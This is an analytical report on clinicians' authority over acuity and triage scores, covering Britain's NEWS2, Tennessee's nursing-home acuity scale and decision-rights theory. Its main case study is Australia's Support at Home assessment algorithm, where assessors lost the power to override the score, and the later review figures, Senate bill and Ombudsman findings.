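# Who decides when an algorithm scores the patient: clinicians' authority over acuity and triage scores

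## What it means to hold authority over a score

An acuity score is a number or level that rates how ill a patient is or how much care the patient needs. A triage score sets how soon, or in what order, staff see or serve patients. Hospitals use these scores to decide which patient on a ward needs a doctor now, or how many nurses the ward needs tonight. Insurers and governments use them to decide who gets a nursing-home place, how many hours of help someone has at home, and who waits. Usually one group designs the score, another enters the patient's data, and often a third pays for whatever follows. Some systems let a clinician who thinks the score is wrong change it or set it aside, while others require the clinician to supply the data and accept the result.

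### From measurements to a bed

Nearly all of these scores have the same parts. Weights or rules turn inputs, which are facts about the patient, into points or probabilities, and these yield a total or a level. The consequence for the patient, such as a bed, a nurse, a funding level or a place in a queue, depends on which side of a cut-off the result falls.

The early warning score that British hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse is simple enough to add up on paper. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) uses six measurements, each worth more points the further it is from normal, and adds 2 points if the patient needs supplemental oxygen. Under the ranges in the College's *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), a patient scores 6 if they are fully alert (0 points) and breathing 22 times a minute (2), with an oxygen saturation of 95% on ordinary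 air (1), a systolic blood pressure of 108 (1), a pulse of 96 (1) and a temperature of 38.3°C (1). The College's *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) puts scores of 5 and 6 in a medium band that calls for an urgent response from someone competent in acute illness. At 7 or above, the responding team must include staff with critical care skills. If the same patient needed oxygen to maintain that saturation, the score would be 8 and the team would have to include those staff.

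In Tennessee, an acuity score helps determine whether TennCare, the state's Medicaid programme (public health insurance for people on low incomes), pays for nursing-home care. Applicants must meet several conditions. One of them, under *Tenn. Comp. R. & Regs. 1200-13-01-.10*, is that they score at least 9 on an acuity scale or that the state separately finds they would be unsafe with a smaller package of help. In its training for assessors, TennCare gives 5 points for a ventilator, 3 for intravenous feeding, 2 for tube feeding and 1 for physical therapy, and caps this whole group of items at 5. A patient on a ventilator who also needs a feeding tube therefore gets no points for the tube. The cap was set in advance, and assessors cannot change it at the bedside.

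Both of these are additive scores that a nurse could check by hand. Rule-based software applies rules that people wrote, whether sums like these or a branching series of questions, and may or may not show the steps. In a learned model, a program fits the weights to the records of past patients, so nobody sets them one by one. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, a 2026 economic evaluation from the United States, covers one such model for emergency departments. The model uses age, sex, vital signs, the main complaint and a few other facts to estimate the patient's chances of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission. Thresholds on those probabilities then determine the recommended level, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The nurse sees a short explanation in ordinary language but could not redo the calculation by hand.

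The question of authority applies to simple scores as well as learned models. The nurses who use that triage model may assign a different level if they disagree, while the Tennessee assessor, whose score comes from simple arithmetic, cannot change the 9. Staff are bound by the procedure that an organisation builds around the number. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) makes this point about machine outputs in general, treating a system's competence, people's reliance on it and the authority its output carries as separate matters. Technique does matter in one way, because a number that is harder to check is also harder to dispute well.

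### Decision rights, formal and real

In this report, a decision right is the recognised power to make a given choice and have it take effect. Many people in a hospital may comment on a score without holding this right, because their comments don't change anything. The rights are also separate for each action. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which concerns research teams, treats permission to propose, approve, execute, stop or escalate as separate grants, and the same separation holds on a ward.

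*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) splits a decision into four steps. Initiation is proposing how to use resources, ratification is choosing which proposals go ahead, implementation is carrying them out, and monitoring is measuring how the people involved performed and rewarding them accordingly. Suppose a patient's ward score comes out at 7. The score works as a proposal to move the patient to a higher-dependency bed (initiation). A doctor accepts the proposal (ratification) and a nurse moves the patient (implementation). At the end of the month, a manager checks how often staff followed the score and speaks to those who didn't (monitoring).

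A fixed score is one that the staff who work with it cannot change or replace. Nobody ratifies its result at the bedside, because the official who adopted the cut-off, perhaps years earlier, already ratified the result for every future patient. The nurse still supplies the facts and implements the decision.

Fama and Jensen set out to explain why organisations survive when the people running them do not own them, and their argument supports both sides of the dispute over scores. They attach great weight to specific knowledge, meaning detailed information that is hard to pass on to someone else, such as what a nurse learns by spending the night with a patient. Where such knowledge is spread through an organisation, they argue that the people who have it should initiate and implement decisions. But people who do not bear the consequences of their decisions may drift from the interests of those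 who do, so someone else should ratify and monitor those decisions. An insurer would cite this second point, since the nurse does not pay for the bed, and the nurse could reply that the insurer's reviewer does not bear the patient's pain when the insurer refuses one. The theory can't settle this, not least because Fama and Jensen confined it to private organisations based on voluntary exchange. Their division of decisions into four steps applies to a state programme better than their conclusions do.

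Holding the right to ratify is also no guarantee of using it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model a principal has the right to decide and an agent makes proposals. The principal learns enough to judge the options for herself with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. An informed principal picks what she likes best. An uninformed one rubber-stamps the agent's proposal, because a suggestion from someone who partly shares her aims beats a blind guess. Her expected payoff is

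E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is the value to her of her best option, α (above 0 and at most 1) is the share of that value she can expect from the agent's favourite option, and g(E) is what it costs her to become informed.

In triage, the nurse takes the principal's place and the score takes the agent's. The fit is loose, since software has no aims of its own, but the algebra is still useful. A score always produces a number, so e is 1. If the nurse has time to form her own view of one patient in five, E is 0.2 and the score determines the other four cases, even though the rules give her the final decision on all five. How much that matters depends on α, which here stands for how well the score tracks what she would want for the patient. If α is 0.9, she gets 92% of the best attainable value, before any deduction for her time. If α is 0.5, she gets 60%. Agreeing with a good score is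 sensible, but she cannot tell a good score from a poor one without spending time she doesn't have.

The roles can also be reversed, with the hospital or payer as principal and the nurse as the agent who examines and recommends. In the model, the agent's effort to find things out benefits the agent only in the fraction 1 − E of cases where the principal does not overrule, so the agent has less reason to look closely the more often the principal overrules. A nurse likewise has less reason to look closely if nothing she finds can change the score. This is an argument against fixed scores even if nurses' judgments are no more accurate than the scores. Many nurses will still look closely out of professional pride and worry about the patient, which the model leaves out.

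Aghion and Tirole name overload and urgency, both common in emergency departments, among the conditions that shift real authority from the superior to the subordinate. In their basic model, an informed principal gets her way, but a nurse who knows that a score is wrong may still let it stand because changing it means a phone call, a form and a mark against her in the monthly figures. Her real authority therefore depends on time, incentives and sanctions as well as on what she knows. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI in workplaces generally, and proposes measuring it partly by whether frontline workers can act on outputs themselves and whether any procedure exists for disagreements between worker and system. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* warns that a checkpoint is merely ceremonial when a person has to approve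 an output but cannot inspect the evidence or really reject it.

### The powers a clinician may have

From weakest to strongest, a clinician may have the power to:

1. see the score;
2. add a note to it;
3. correct the inputs;
4. escalate, which means referring a disputed output to someone else, who decides whether it changes;
5. override with permission, replacing the output with her own once a superior or a panel agrees;
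6. override alone, so that her version takes effect at once;
7. decline to use the system and decide without it.

Seeing the score informs the clinician, and writing a note informs whoever reads it, but neither changes the score or what follows from it. A good note can persuade, but only if it reaches someone with the authority to decide, which its writer lacks.

Correcting the inputs looks much more like authority, because it involves real discretion. Input control is power over the data entered into a system, but not over how the system scores them. TennCare's assessors answer most questions about daily functioning with one of four options. "Usually" means that the applicant needs help one to three days a week and "usually not" means four or more, so either answer could fit somebody whose needs vary from week to week. The training material also asks assessors to write down what they observe,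 for instance that an applicant who reports being unable to get out of bed met them at the door. All of this shapes the total, but assessors cannot add a question, change a weight or shift the cut-off, so they cannot correct a wrong result when every answer is true.

That situation is probably common. *Unravelling emergency department triage in everyday practice*, a 2026 study based on observation and interviews in three Danish emergency departments, found that the standard triage parameters frequently missed important clinical cues. Staff filled the gaps using ambulance handovers, their observation of the patient and their experience. The study was qualitative and did not measure how often a missed cue would have changed the outcome.

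Real systems combine these powers in odd ways. With the British early warning score, ward staff have no say over the points or the thresholds, and the College wants both left unaltered when hospitals computerise them. But it also says the score is "not a substitute for competent clinical judgement", and recommends that concern about a patient should always override the score if the professional thinks the patient needs more care. This override can only increase care. A nurse may call for help at a total of 2, but the recommendation does not entitle her to ignore a 7. Clinical teams also have a narrow power to decline the score. They may stop recording it when it no longer suits the patient, such as someone on an end-of-life pathway, provided they discuss this with the patient or family.

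### A patient at 28

An invented case shows how much the powers differ. Suppose a health authority pays for night-time nursing visits to anyone who scores 30 or more on a five-item form. Mrs Hale, who is 81, gets 8 points for mobility, 7 for washing and toileting, 6 for medicines, 4 for a leg wound and 3 for memory. Her total is 28, so she gets no visits. All five answers are correct, but the form has no question about who else lives in the house. Mrs Hale's husband helps her to the toilet at night and gives her the 2 a.m. tablets, and on Monday he went into hospital.

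On Monday evening, Mrs Hale's nurse knows that her patient will be alone. If she can only see the score, she can do nothing about this through the system. If she can add a note, she can write "husband in hospital, alone at night" next to the score, but it stays at 28. Being able to correct the inputs doesn't help either, because they contain no mistake. If a colleague had recorded the wound at too mild a stage, correcting it might legitimately have brought the total to 30.

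If the nurse can escalate, she sends the case to a panel, which may grant the visits, refuse them or suggest something else. The panel meets on Thursday, so Mrs Hale spends three nights alone first. If the nurse can override with permission, she enters "night visits" herself and her manager countersigns. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the nurse then initiates the decision and the manager ratifies it, whereas under escalation she hands over the whole decision. In practice the two powers are hard to distinguish, and the usefulness of either depends largely on how quickly and willingly the other person agrees.

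If the nurse can override the score alone, the visits start on Monday night, and she records her reason and answers for the decision. If she can decline to use the form, there is no score of 28 to explain away or to influence her judgement. (Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, has been studied in experiments.) Declining the form is the strongest of these powers, but it is useless if the authority pays only for patients who have a score, because Mrs Hale would then get no visits.

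There is a decent case for withholding the two strongest powers. Suppose the authority can fund ten sets of visits and ten people have scored 30 or more. If Mrs Hale's nurse uses one of these powers to get her visits, she takes the place of someone who scored 31 and whose nurse followed the rules. A cut-off treats people with the same answers alike, whereas a nurse who knows one patient well knows nothing about the others on the list. But an absent husband is the kind of fact that ought to count, and the form doesn't record it. Whether to withhold the powers depends on how often forms miss such facts and how often nurses misjudge them, and we can't work out either rate from Mrs Hale's case.

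Meanwhile, the nurse has a quicker way to start the visits. The form gives 7 points for needing help with washing and toileting four to six days a week, and 9 for needing it every day. Mrs Hale needs it five days a week. If the nurse ticks "every day", the total becomes 30 and the visits start without anyone else's agreement. The nurse would be using her control over the inputs to secretly override the score.

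The nurse has also signed a false record. TennCare's assessors certify their assessments with a signature and are trained to read the strong wording above it carefully. If an auditor finds the false answer, the nurse faces the consequences alone. Other clinicians will plan Mrs Hale's care from that record. The authority's data will show that a woman who needs daily help scored 30, so the form will seem to work and no one will learn that it needs a question about carers. Patients with scrupulous nurses will lose out to patients with relaxed ones. The temptation to falsify an answer grows when the honest routes are slower and less certain, which is a reason to be suspicious of any fixed score whose totals bunch just above the cut-off.

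In Tennessee, people like Mrs Hale who score below 9 can still qualify honestly if the state approves a Safety Determination. TennCare's *Safety Determination Request Form* (2016) covers people who score between 5 and 8 and would be unsafe with the smaller package of services. The grounds include a significant change in the condition of the applicant's main caregiver. The person making the request must attach a needs assessment that includes needs "not reflected in the PAE" (the pre-admission evaluation, which produces the score), an account of the past six months' care, in most cases a plan of care, and an explanation of why the smaller package, then capped at $15,000, would not be enough. TennCare denies incomplete requests. The state therefore accepts that true answers can add up to the wrong result, but it keeps the authority to decide when that has happened.

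### What to ask of any score

Three different parties may control a score's inputs, its output and its consequence. In Tennessee, the assessor has a large say in the inputs, the state's scale determines the output, and the state decides whether to pay despite the score. A nurse who fully controls the output may still have no control over the consequence if there is no bed.

Even schemes that favour clinicians tend to make disagreeing with an algorithm more work than agreeing with it. *A nursing perspective on human-AI collaboration in personalized breast cancer care pathways* proposes that licensed clinicians keep the final say over AI recommendations. Under its proposal, a clinician who overrides a recommendation should document the system's output, her detailed reasons, the patient's preferences and the action taken, and a disagreement with potentially high-risk outcomes should go to a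 designated authority for review. Each of these proposals is defensible on safety grounds. But only clinicians who disagree have to complete the override record, and a tired nurse at the end of a shift will notice the extra work.

Another question is who answers for the result. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* warns that people may be blamed for outcomes they could not meaningfully control. If Mrs Hale falls on her way to the toilet on Wednesday night, those who could be blamed are the nurse who filled in the form truthfully, the panel that was due to meet the next day, and the official who once settled on 30.

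## Australia's home-care algorithm, which assessors may not overrule

Older Australians who need help to stay in their own homes can apply to Support at Home, a government programme that began on 1 November 2025 under the Aged Care Act 2024. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers into a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). One algorithm turns those answers into a funding level (an acuity score), and another turns them into a priority category (a triage score). Assessors may not replace either score, even if they think it is wrong and however well qualified they are.

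Nurses in the US state of Arkansas had already lost similar control over home-care hours. The Australian change is unusually well documented from inside government, because officials have had to explain it to the Senate and release some of their emails about it under freedom-of-information law.

### From the interview to the budget

The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessor in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals. The assessment can then take up to three hours for someone with complex needs. Officials told a Senate hearing in 2026 that assessors do about 24% of assessments by telephone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. By telephone, assessors can't watch an applicant get out of a chair and have to rely on the applicant's own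 account.

The IAT contains 11 validated instruments, which are standard tests that researchers have checked against other measures of the same thing. Assessors use the ones that fit the applicant's circumstances. Six appear in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a bundle of emails, briefing notes and a consultants' report. One of the six tests mobility, one screens for depression, two test memory and thinking (including one for Indigenous Australians) and two measure incontinence.

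The classification algorithm then works through three layers. The first covers what the applicant can do, the second how well their present arrangements meet their needs, and the third "compounding factors", which make matters harder for this applicant than for others with similar abilities and support. An official explained in an email of 19 October 2025 that the Aged Care Rules 2025 spell out the first two layers but not the regression equations that make up the third. A regression equation is a weighted sum whose weights are usually fitted to past records. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the department insists the algorithm is rules-based and not machine learning. That description fits the first two layers, but the third is closer to a learned model if its weights were fitted to past records.

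The result is one of eight Support at Home levels, a classification under the Commonwealth Home Support Programme (an older programme for people with lower needs), or a finding that the applicant is not eligible for ongoing help at home. A separate algorithm assigns people who qualify for Support at Home to one of four priority categories. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home* (2025) lists these as urgent, high, medium and standard, and says that they depend on care needs, living arrangements and other factors. The IAT improves on Mrs Hale's form, which did not ask who else lived in the house. But the category would affect only how long she waited for funding, which starts when money becomes available.

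Assessors can also type notes into free-text fields, but neither algorithm uses them. Julia Atkinson, the department's assistant secretary for home support operations, told the senators that feeding the notes into the algorithm was "not practical". She said they were "not in any sense meaningless", because the assessor uses them to write a support plan, which sets out the services the person needs. An observation that fits none of the IAT's set answers can therefore affect how someone spends their budget but not the size of the budget. Assessors in the trials had told the department that they valued these fields.

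Finally, an assessment delegate, who has the legal power to decide, issues the decision. The applicant receives a letter with the classification, a quarterly budget and a list of approved services.

### What one level is worth

The table below is based on the annual budgets that took effect on 1 July 2026, as listed in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026). The last column shows how much a person loses each year if the algorithm places them one level lower than their needs warrant. Amounts are in Australian dollars, and percentages are shares of the budget the person should have had.

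| Correct level | Annual budget | Annual loss if placed one level too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11,010 | no ongoing Support at Home budget |
| 2 | $16,451 | $5,441 (33%) |
| 3 | $22,537 | $6,085 (27%) |
| 4 | $30,469 | $7,932 (26%) |
| 5 | $40,730 | $10,261 (25%) |
| 6 | $49,365 | $8,636 (17%) |
| 7 | $59,660 | $10,295 (17%) |
| 8 | $80,137 | $20,477 (26%) |

Being classified one level too low costs people with the greatest needs the most money. Someone placed at level 7 instead of level 8 loses more than $20,000 a year, nearly the value of a level 3 package. The proportional loss is largest at the lowest levels, where someone placed at level 1 instead of level 2 loses a third of their funding. Savings can't cover the shortfall for long, because people may carry over only $1,000 or 10% of a quarter's budget, whichever is higher. The figures have changed slightly since July because subsidy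 rates rose again on 1 October 2026 to help providers meet a pay rise for nurses, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Funding for Support at Home aged care nurses’ award wage increase*.

An error in the other direction costs the government the same amount, and someone else in the queue waits longer for it.

People already receiving help under the old four-level scheme kept their funding when they moved to the new one, but some lose much more than one step if they are later reassessed. The person who started the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* writes that their partner, who has a brain tumour, went from level 3 of the old four to level 3 of the new eight. On the July figures, that is a fall from $43,149 to $22,537, or 48%. This is one family's account, and it doesn't establish whether the old level was too high or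 the new one too low. Under the old scheme, though, a person made the judgement and could have been asked to defend it.

### How assessors lost the override

The IAT's developers began prototyping in 2020, and in 2022 they ran a small trial, overseen by Flinders University, in which assessors tried the tool on actors playing older people. Atkinson told the Senate that assessors could override the result during that trial. HelloCare (2026) reports that Lynda Henderson, an aged-care consultant who worked on the design, has called the system the government eventually introduced a fundamental betrayal of what she and her colleagues meant to build.

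A much larger trial followed in April 2023. Over three months assessors completed 22,002 assessments, and the department planned to use the data to build the classification system. It asked a consultancy, Taylor Fry, whether the data were good enough for that. Taylor Fry's review, in the bundle that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released, mainly gives an opinion on data for a classification system that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. The consultants thought it prudent to run any such system for a period before money depended on it. Their scope did not include whether the system would perform well enough to "remove the role of a human decision-maker", and they did not examine the modelling. They urged the department not to rely on their opinion alone.

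They also found that some of the data were thin. The depression scale and the two incontinence scales each had results from fewer than 3% of participants (under 660 people). Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few participants met the criteria for those tests. That is reasonable, but it still leaves little data for working out how much help such people need. Few people took the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors to use them.

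The department has since cited the 22,000 assessments when asked how anyone knows that the algorithm gets the right result. The assessments do not establish this, because the trial collected data to build an algorithm and so could not also have tested the finished one. Taylor Fry had also expressly declined to say whether humans could be removed from the decision.

Greg Pugh, the department's first assistant secretary for access and home support, told the Senate that the government had decided to use an algorithm in the 2024–25 budget, of May 2024. When senators asked who had decided to remove the assessors' override, he said only that the decision was "made by government". Senators also heard that this decision came in the lead-up to the same budget. Yet the department had promised assessors an override function in its guidance, Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation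 pathway*.

Officials were still settling the wording in October 2025, less than three weeks before the programme began. On 14 October, Pugh received an email headed "Dot points on override", which set out the department's view of the law. Under section 65 of the Act, delegates approve a person's access to funded services. Under section 78, they decide the person's classification level and must use the criteria, methods or procedures that the rules prescribe.

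The new edition of the assessment manual, version 8.1, was due out on 31 October, the day before the programme started. It kept a short list of overrides. Assessors could still depart from the IAT's result to recommend:

- short-term help, such as the Restorative Care Pathway (a few months of mainly physiotherapy and similar treatment), the End-of-Life Pathway or transition care;
- residential care, so long as they were not recommending ongoing home support as well.

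Assessors could not move anyone between ongoing levels; the department's example was a change from level 3 to level 4. Talking points for calls to the assessment organisations stated that when an assessor recommends ongoing home support, the outcome "must be accepted by the assessor". There was no exception for First Nations people, although assessors could choose culturally appropriate instruments within the IAT.

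The talking points described all this as a clarification of the manual. Officials had also prepared answers to awkward questions, and one began with a fairer description: "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement".

The override button stayed in the software. An assessor who pressed it would be prompted for a reason, and the department planned to monitor its use and raise improper overrides with her employer as part of managing the employer's contract. Officials promised to be "supportive and educational" while everyone adjusted. The barrier is therefore an instruction backed by a contract, and removing it would depend more on a decision about authority than on new engineering.

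The legal argument for the instruction is open to dispute. The department says that rule 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules is prescriptive and does not allow a classification other than the one the IAT produces. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that the rule does not mention overriding, and that nobody had suggested such a ban when the Rules came before the Senate's scrutiny committee, on which he sits. Both can be right, because a rule that gives exact criteria for each level leaves a delegate no discretion to choose a different one, even if it never uses the word "override". That official's email of 19 October is a harder problem for the department. If the Rules leave out the equations in the third layer, a delegate cannot work out from the Rules alone which level the law requires, and has to rely on the software. The department says that it acted on clear legal guidance, but outsiders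 can't check this because it blacked out pages of the October correspondence under the exemption for legally privileged material.

Sources give different dates for the removal, mostly because they are dating different events. Testimony in The Medical Republic puts the government's decision before the May 2024 budget and its effect on 1 November 2025. The new manual is dated 31 October. HelloCare dates the loss to November, when it took effect for assessors. According to the petition, the department warned the aged care minister, Sam Rae, three days before the launch that assessors would have no power to override, which would mean 29 October. These dates don't explain why officials were still working out the legal position in October 2025 if the government had settled the matter almost eighteen months before. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal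 agencies, later offered an explanation. According to Orange City Life, he concluded that officials had not understood important parts of the rules they themselves had drawn up, and perhaps still did not.

### The decision to run the algorithm

At the Senate hearing, David Pocock, an independent senator, asked what purpose the delegate serves if she is the decision-maker but can't change what the tool produces. Atkinson answered that the delegate provides "a point of check and balance" by making sure that assessors have filled in the tool as their training requires. "The outcome of the algorithm is not the decision taken by the assessor," she said. In her account, the assessor decides "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers accurately represent the person just assessed.

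This is an accurate description of the job, and the job is worth doing. If someone records that an applicant walks unaided, when he walked unaided only as far as the front door, the applicant will get too little help. A second person who reads the record may catch the mistake. The department says the IAT is "only as strong as the information entered into it", and a good assessor does improve that information.

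But Atkinson's answer describes control over the inputs, not authority over the result. Under section 78, the delegate has formal authority to decide the classification, but the rules allow only one answer. As in Tennessee, the government made the real choice when it wrote the rules.

The difference matters when the record is accurate and the result is still wrong. An assessor might check every answer for a man whose illness is moving fast, find them all true, and still believe that level 4 will not keep him safe until Christmas. On Atkinson's account, she has already made her decision, which was to run the algorithm on true answers. The correction procedure doesn't help, because it covers only errors in the assessment, which the delegate must report within 42 days. Within 28 days of receiving his notice, the man himself may ask the department in writing to reconsider.

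It is odd to give the right to object to the person being assessed, who is old, ill enough to need help and perhaps losing his memory, and not to the assessor, who is in the room and trained to see that the level is wrong. A registered supporter may write for him if he has one. Officials at the hearing could not tell senators how many times delegates had challenged an outcome. The people best placed to notice mistakes have no formal way to count them in the department's system.

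### The department's case

The department defends the fixed score mainly as fairer. Pugh told the senators that "the old system wasn't working" because it left so much to discretion that people with similar clinical needs received vastly different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. He said that in 2024–25 assessors approved 20–25% of home-care packages at level four, the highest of the old levels, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. He added that some people had received more than they needed, and pointed to $4 billion in unspent funds that had accumulated under the old scheme.

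The second part of the case is that aged-care funding is limited. The department says a standard method lets it allocate support consistently and equitably, so that people with similar characteristics and functional needs get the same level of funding. On the figures in the table above, moving three people from level 4 to level 5 costs about $30,800 a year, slightly more than a whole package for someone at level 4 who is still waiting. Assessors do not see the person waiting. If they could override the algorithm, they would keep meeting people who could use more support and seldom meet anyone who could manage with less.

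The department also says that assessors still use clinical judgement in the interview, the choice of instruments and the support plan. It has promised to monitor the results and refine the algorithm. Applicants can ask for a review.

Much of this is persuasive. A gap between 20–25% and 60% is hard to put down to chance, and the families it disadvantaged had no way of knowing. Differences in age, remoteness or illness might explain part of it, but Pugh did not say how much, so it is impossible to tell whether the high-spending places were too generous or the others too strict. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because a budget can go unspent either because the assessor set it too high or because no provider has a carer to send. The government also underspent by $1.4 billion in the last financial year, an MP told Parliament, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override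 of Support at Home Algorithms*. Rae himself blamed the underspending on providers' capacity.

The algorithm can't make assessments fully consistent. It gives the same level to the same answers, but two assessors may record different answers for the same person, particularly if one visits and the other telephones. The department removed assessors' discretion at the end of the assessment, but they still have it at the beginning, where it is harder to see because nobody has to give a reason for ticking one box rather than the next. Fairness also requires more than consistency, since the algorithm could underrate everyone with a certain illness in every state.

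Something like this seems to have happened with motor neurone disease, which can destroy a person's ability to move, speak and swallow within months. Liao reports that on 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for people with the disease, after the IAT had repeatedly underrated the urgency of rapidly worsening cases. The pathway is sensible and consistent with the department's principle, because everyone with the diagnosis gets the same treatment. But the government noticed the omission only after someone had suffered from it, and the next fast illness that the tool underrates will need its own pathway. According to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*, the Ombudsman's report includes a family's complaint about a mother with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite considerable needs.

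The strongest point in the department's favour comes from the Ombudsman's criticism of it. The Ombudsman found that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications the job requires, and had not enforced the quality controls in its contracts with the assessment organisations, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which cites *The Guardian*. An override is only as reliable as the judgement of the person who makes it, so anyone who wants assessors to have the last word should want those checks done first. The same finding also weakens the department's case, because it relies on those assessors for every answer the algorithm uses.

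### How often the algorithm is wrong

Nobody has published a measurement of the algorithm's accuracy. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman's investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong outcome. He criticised how the department designed, explained and supervised the system. His report therefore does not show whether the algorithm is accurate.

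The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the IAT among the features of the programme that are "all too often accelerating decline". It also lists long waits, co-payments and rising prices, so it does not isolate the effect of the tool. Ageing Australia, which represents providers, says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers receive the budgets and so have an interest in larger ones, but they also see the clients every week.

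An academic critique in Aged Care Insite objects that each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate, and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. If each instrument gave a misleading result for 5% of people, independently of the others, someone who took all 11 would have a 43% chance of at least one misleading result (1 − 0.95¹¹). The real figure must be lower for most people, who take only some of the tests. A single misleading result also matters only if it moves the person across the boundary between two levels, and errors may cancel out. The size of the problem is unknown because, according to the critique, no studies show how well integrated assessments predict the services people go on to use or how they fare.

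The closest available data are the requests for review. Pugh told the Senate hearing that there had been about 800 since 1 November 2025. The department had finalised 181 of them and changed the decision in 24, or 13%. David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, citing Senate estimates hearings, reports 989 requests in the first five months, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. That is an increase from about 14 requests a month to about 198. Batt is an opposition MP who supports restoring the override.

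By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of the 989 review requests. According to Liao, it affirmed 92 decisions, varied or set aside 132, recorded 215 requests as withdrawn and found that 102 had no legal standing. These total 541, leaving 65 finalised reviews without a published result.

The department changed 132 of the 224 decisions it is known to have reconsidered, or 59%. If the missing 65 requests all reached a decision, the true share is between 46% and 68%, depending on their outcomes. The 132 changed decisions are 22% of all 606 requests, but that total includes withdrawn and invalid requests, which don't show whether the original decision was right.

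Even so, this is not the algorithm's error rate, because people ask for a review when they are unhappy with the result and have the energy to write a letter. Errors are bound to be more common among them than among everyone assessed. The department has mentioned more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If assessors kept up that pace, they completed about 83,000 in the five months it took to collect 989 requests, and about 1.2% of people asked for a review. That low rate is limited reassurance, because the other 98.8% include people who did not know they could object and people who were too ill to try, as well as people who were content.

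It's also unclear what the reviewers changed, because the requests cover all kinds of decisions by assessment organisations, including eligibility. If rule 81-10 binds reviewers as strictly as the department says it binds delegates, a reviewer can correct a wrong answer but can't change the level that correct answers produce. Most of the changed classifications would then come from corrected answers, and cases like that of the man at level 4 would be among the 92 affirmed.

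### Giving some of the power back

Since June 2026, politicians and officials have proposed several remedies that differ a good deal in how much power they would return to the assessor. The government first ordered a rapid review of how the system sets priorities, which returned no power to assessors. The Weekly SOURCE (2026) confirmed that the review would not include human oversight.

The opposition then introduced the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026. The Senate passed it on 2 July with the support of its joint sponsors, the Coalition, the Greens and Pocock (Australian Greens, *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). The bill would let qualified assessors override the result on their own. According to Aged Care Insite, they could do so if they believed that the IAT had under-identified a person's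 needs or priority. On that description, assessors could raise a result but not lower it, similar to the British rule that concern about a patient can add to the care required by the early warning score. The bill would also require the department to explain in each decision notice how it had used the tool, and would give people assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they think the algorithm got it wrong.

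An upward-only override would address patients' main fear but not the Treasury's concerns. The bill's supporters have not said how they would keep the old regional differences from returning, and assessors who could only raise a level would presumably increase total spending. The bill has stalled. Labor voted against it in the Senate and holds a majority in the House of Representatives, where a bill must also pass. The petition claims that the government is blocking it there. It had evidently not become law by November, because the Ombudsman was still asking for a change in the law in late October and a Senate committee was doing the same in November.

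As the bill passed the Senate, Rae promised that the government would develop its own oversight mechanism over the winter, according to Egan (2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). In July he announced the mechanism, an escalation pathway for complex cases. An assessor who thinks the funding level does not match the person's needs can refer the case to the department. Assessors can also change what they have entered, but the algorithm still sets the level. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people deal with the aged-care system, called this "a sensible approach" and asked for more detail on how to appeal.

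The pathway at least lets an assessor make the department look at a case, which is better than having to stay silent. It should also give officials the record of disagreements they lacked at the hearing. But if a wrong level is corrected by revising the inputs until a better level comes out, the pathway encourages her to change true answers, as Mrs Hale's nurse was tempted to do, except that the department would know. Anderson doubted that the procedure was sufficient.

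On 16 October the government went further and announced a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. Judging by its name, it could resemble the boards that grant exceptions to liver-transplant rankings, but its value will depend on who decides, how fast, and whether reviewers may set a level that the algorithm did not produce. A decision that takes months would come too late for someone who is deteriorating by the week. Assessors would still have to ask someone else to change the level.

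Anderson published his report ten days later, on 26 October. He found the department's administration of the assessment system unreasonable and made ten recommendations. The main one would let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when an outcome is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. This would give a real decision right to the delegate, who is already the decision-maker under section 78, and it is probably the neatest legal fix on offer. But the best-interests ground is very broad. Another $10,000 of care would be in almost any older person's best interests, so Parliament would have to say how delegates should weigh one person's interests against those of others in the queue. The department only noted the recommendation and pointed to its escalation process.

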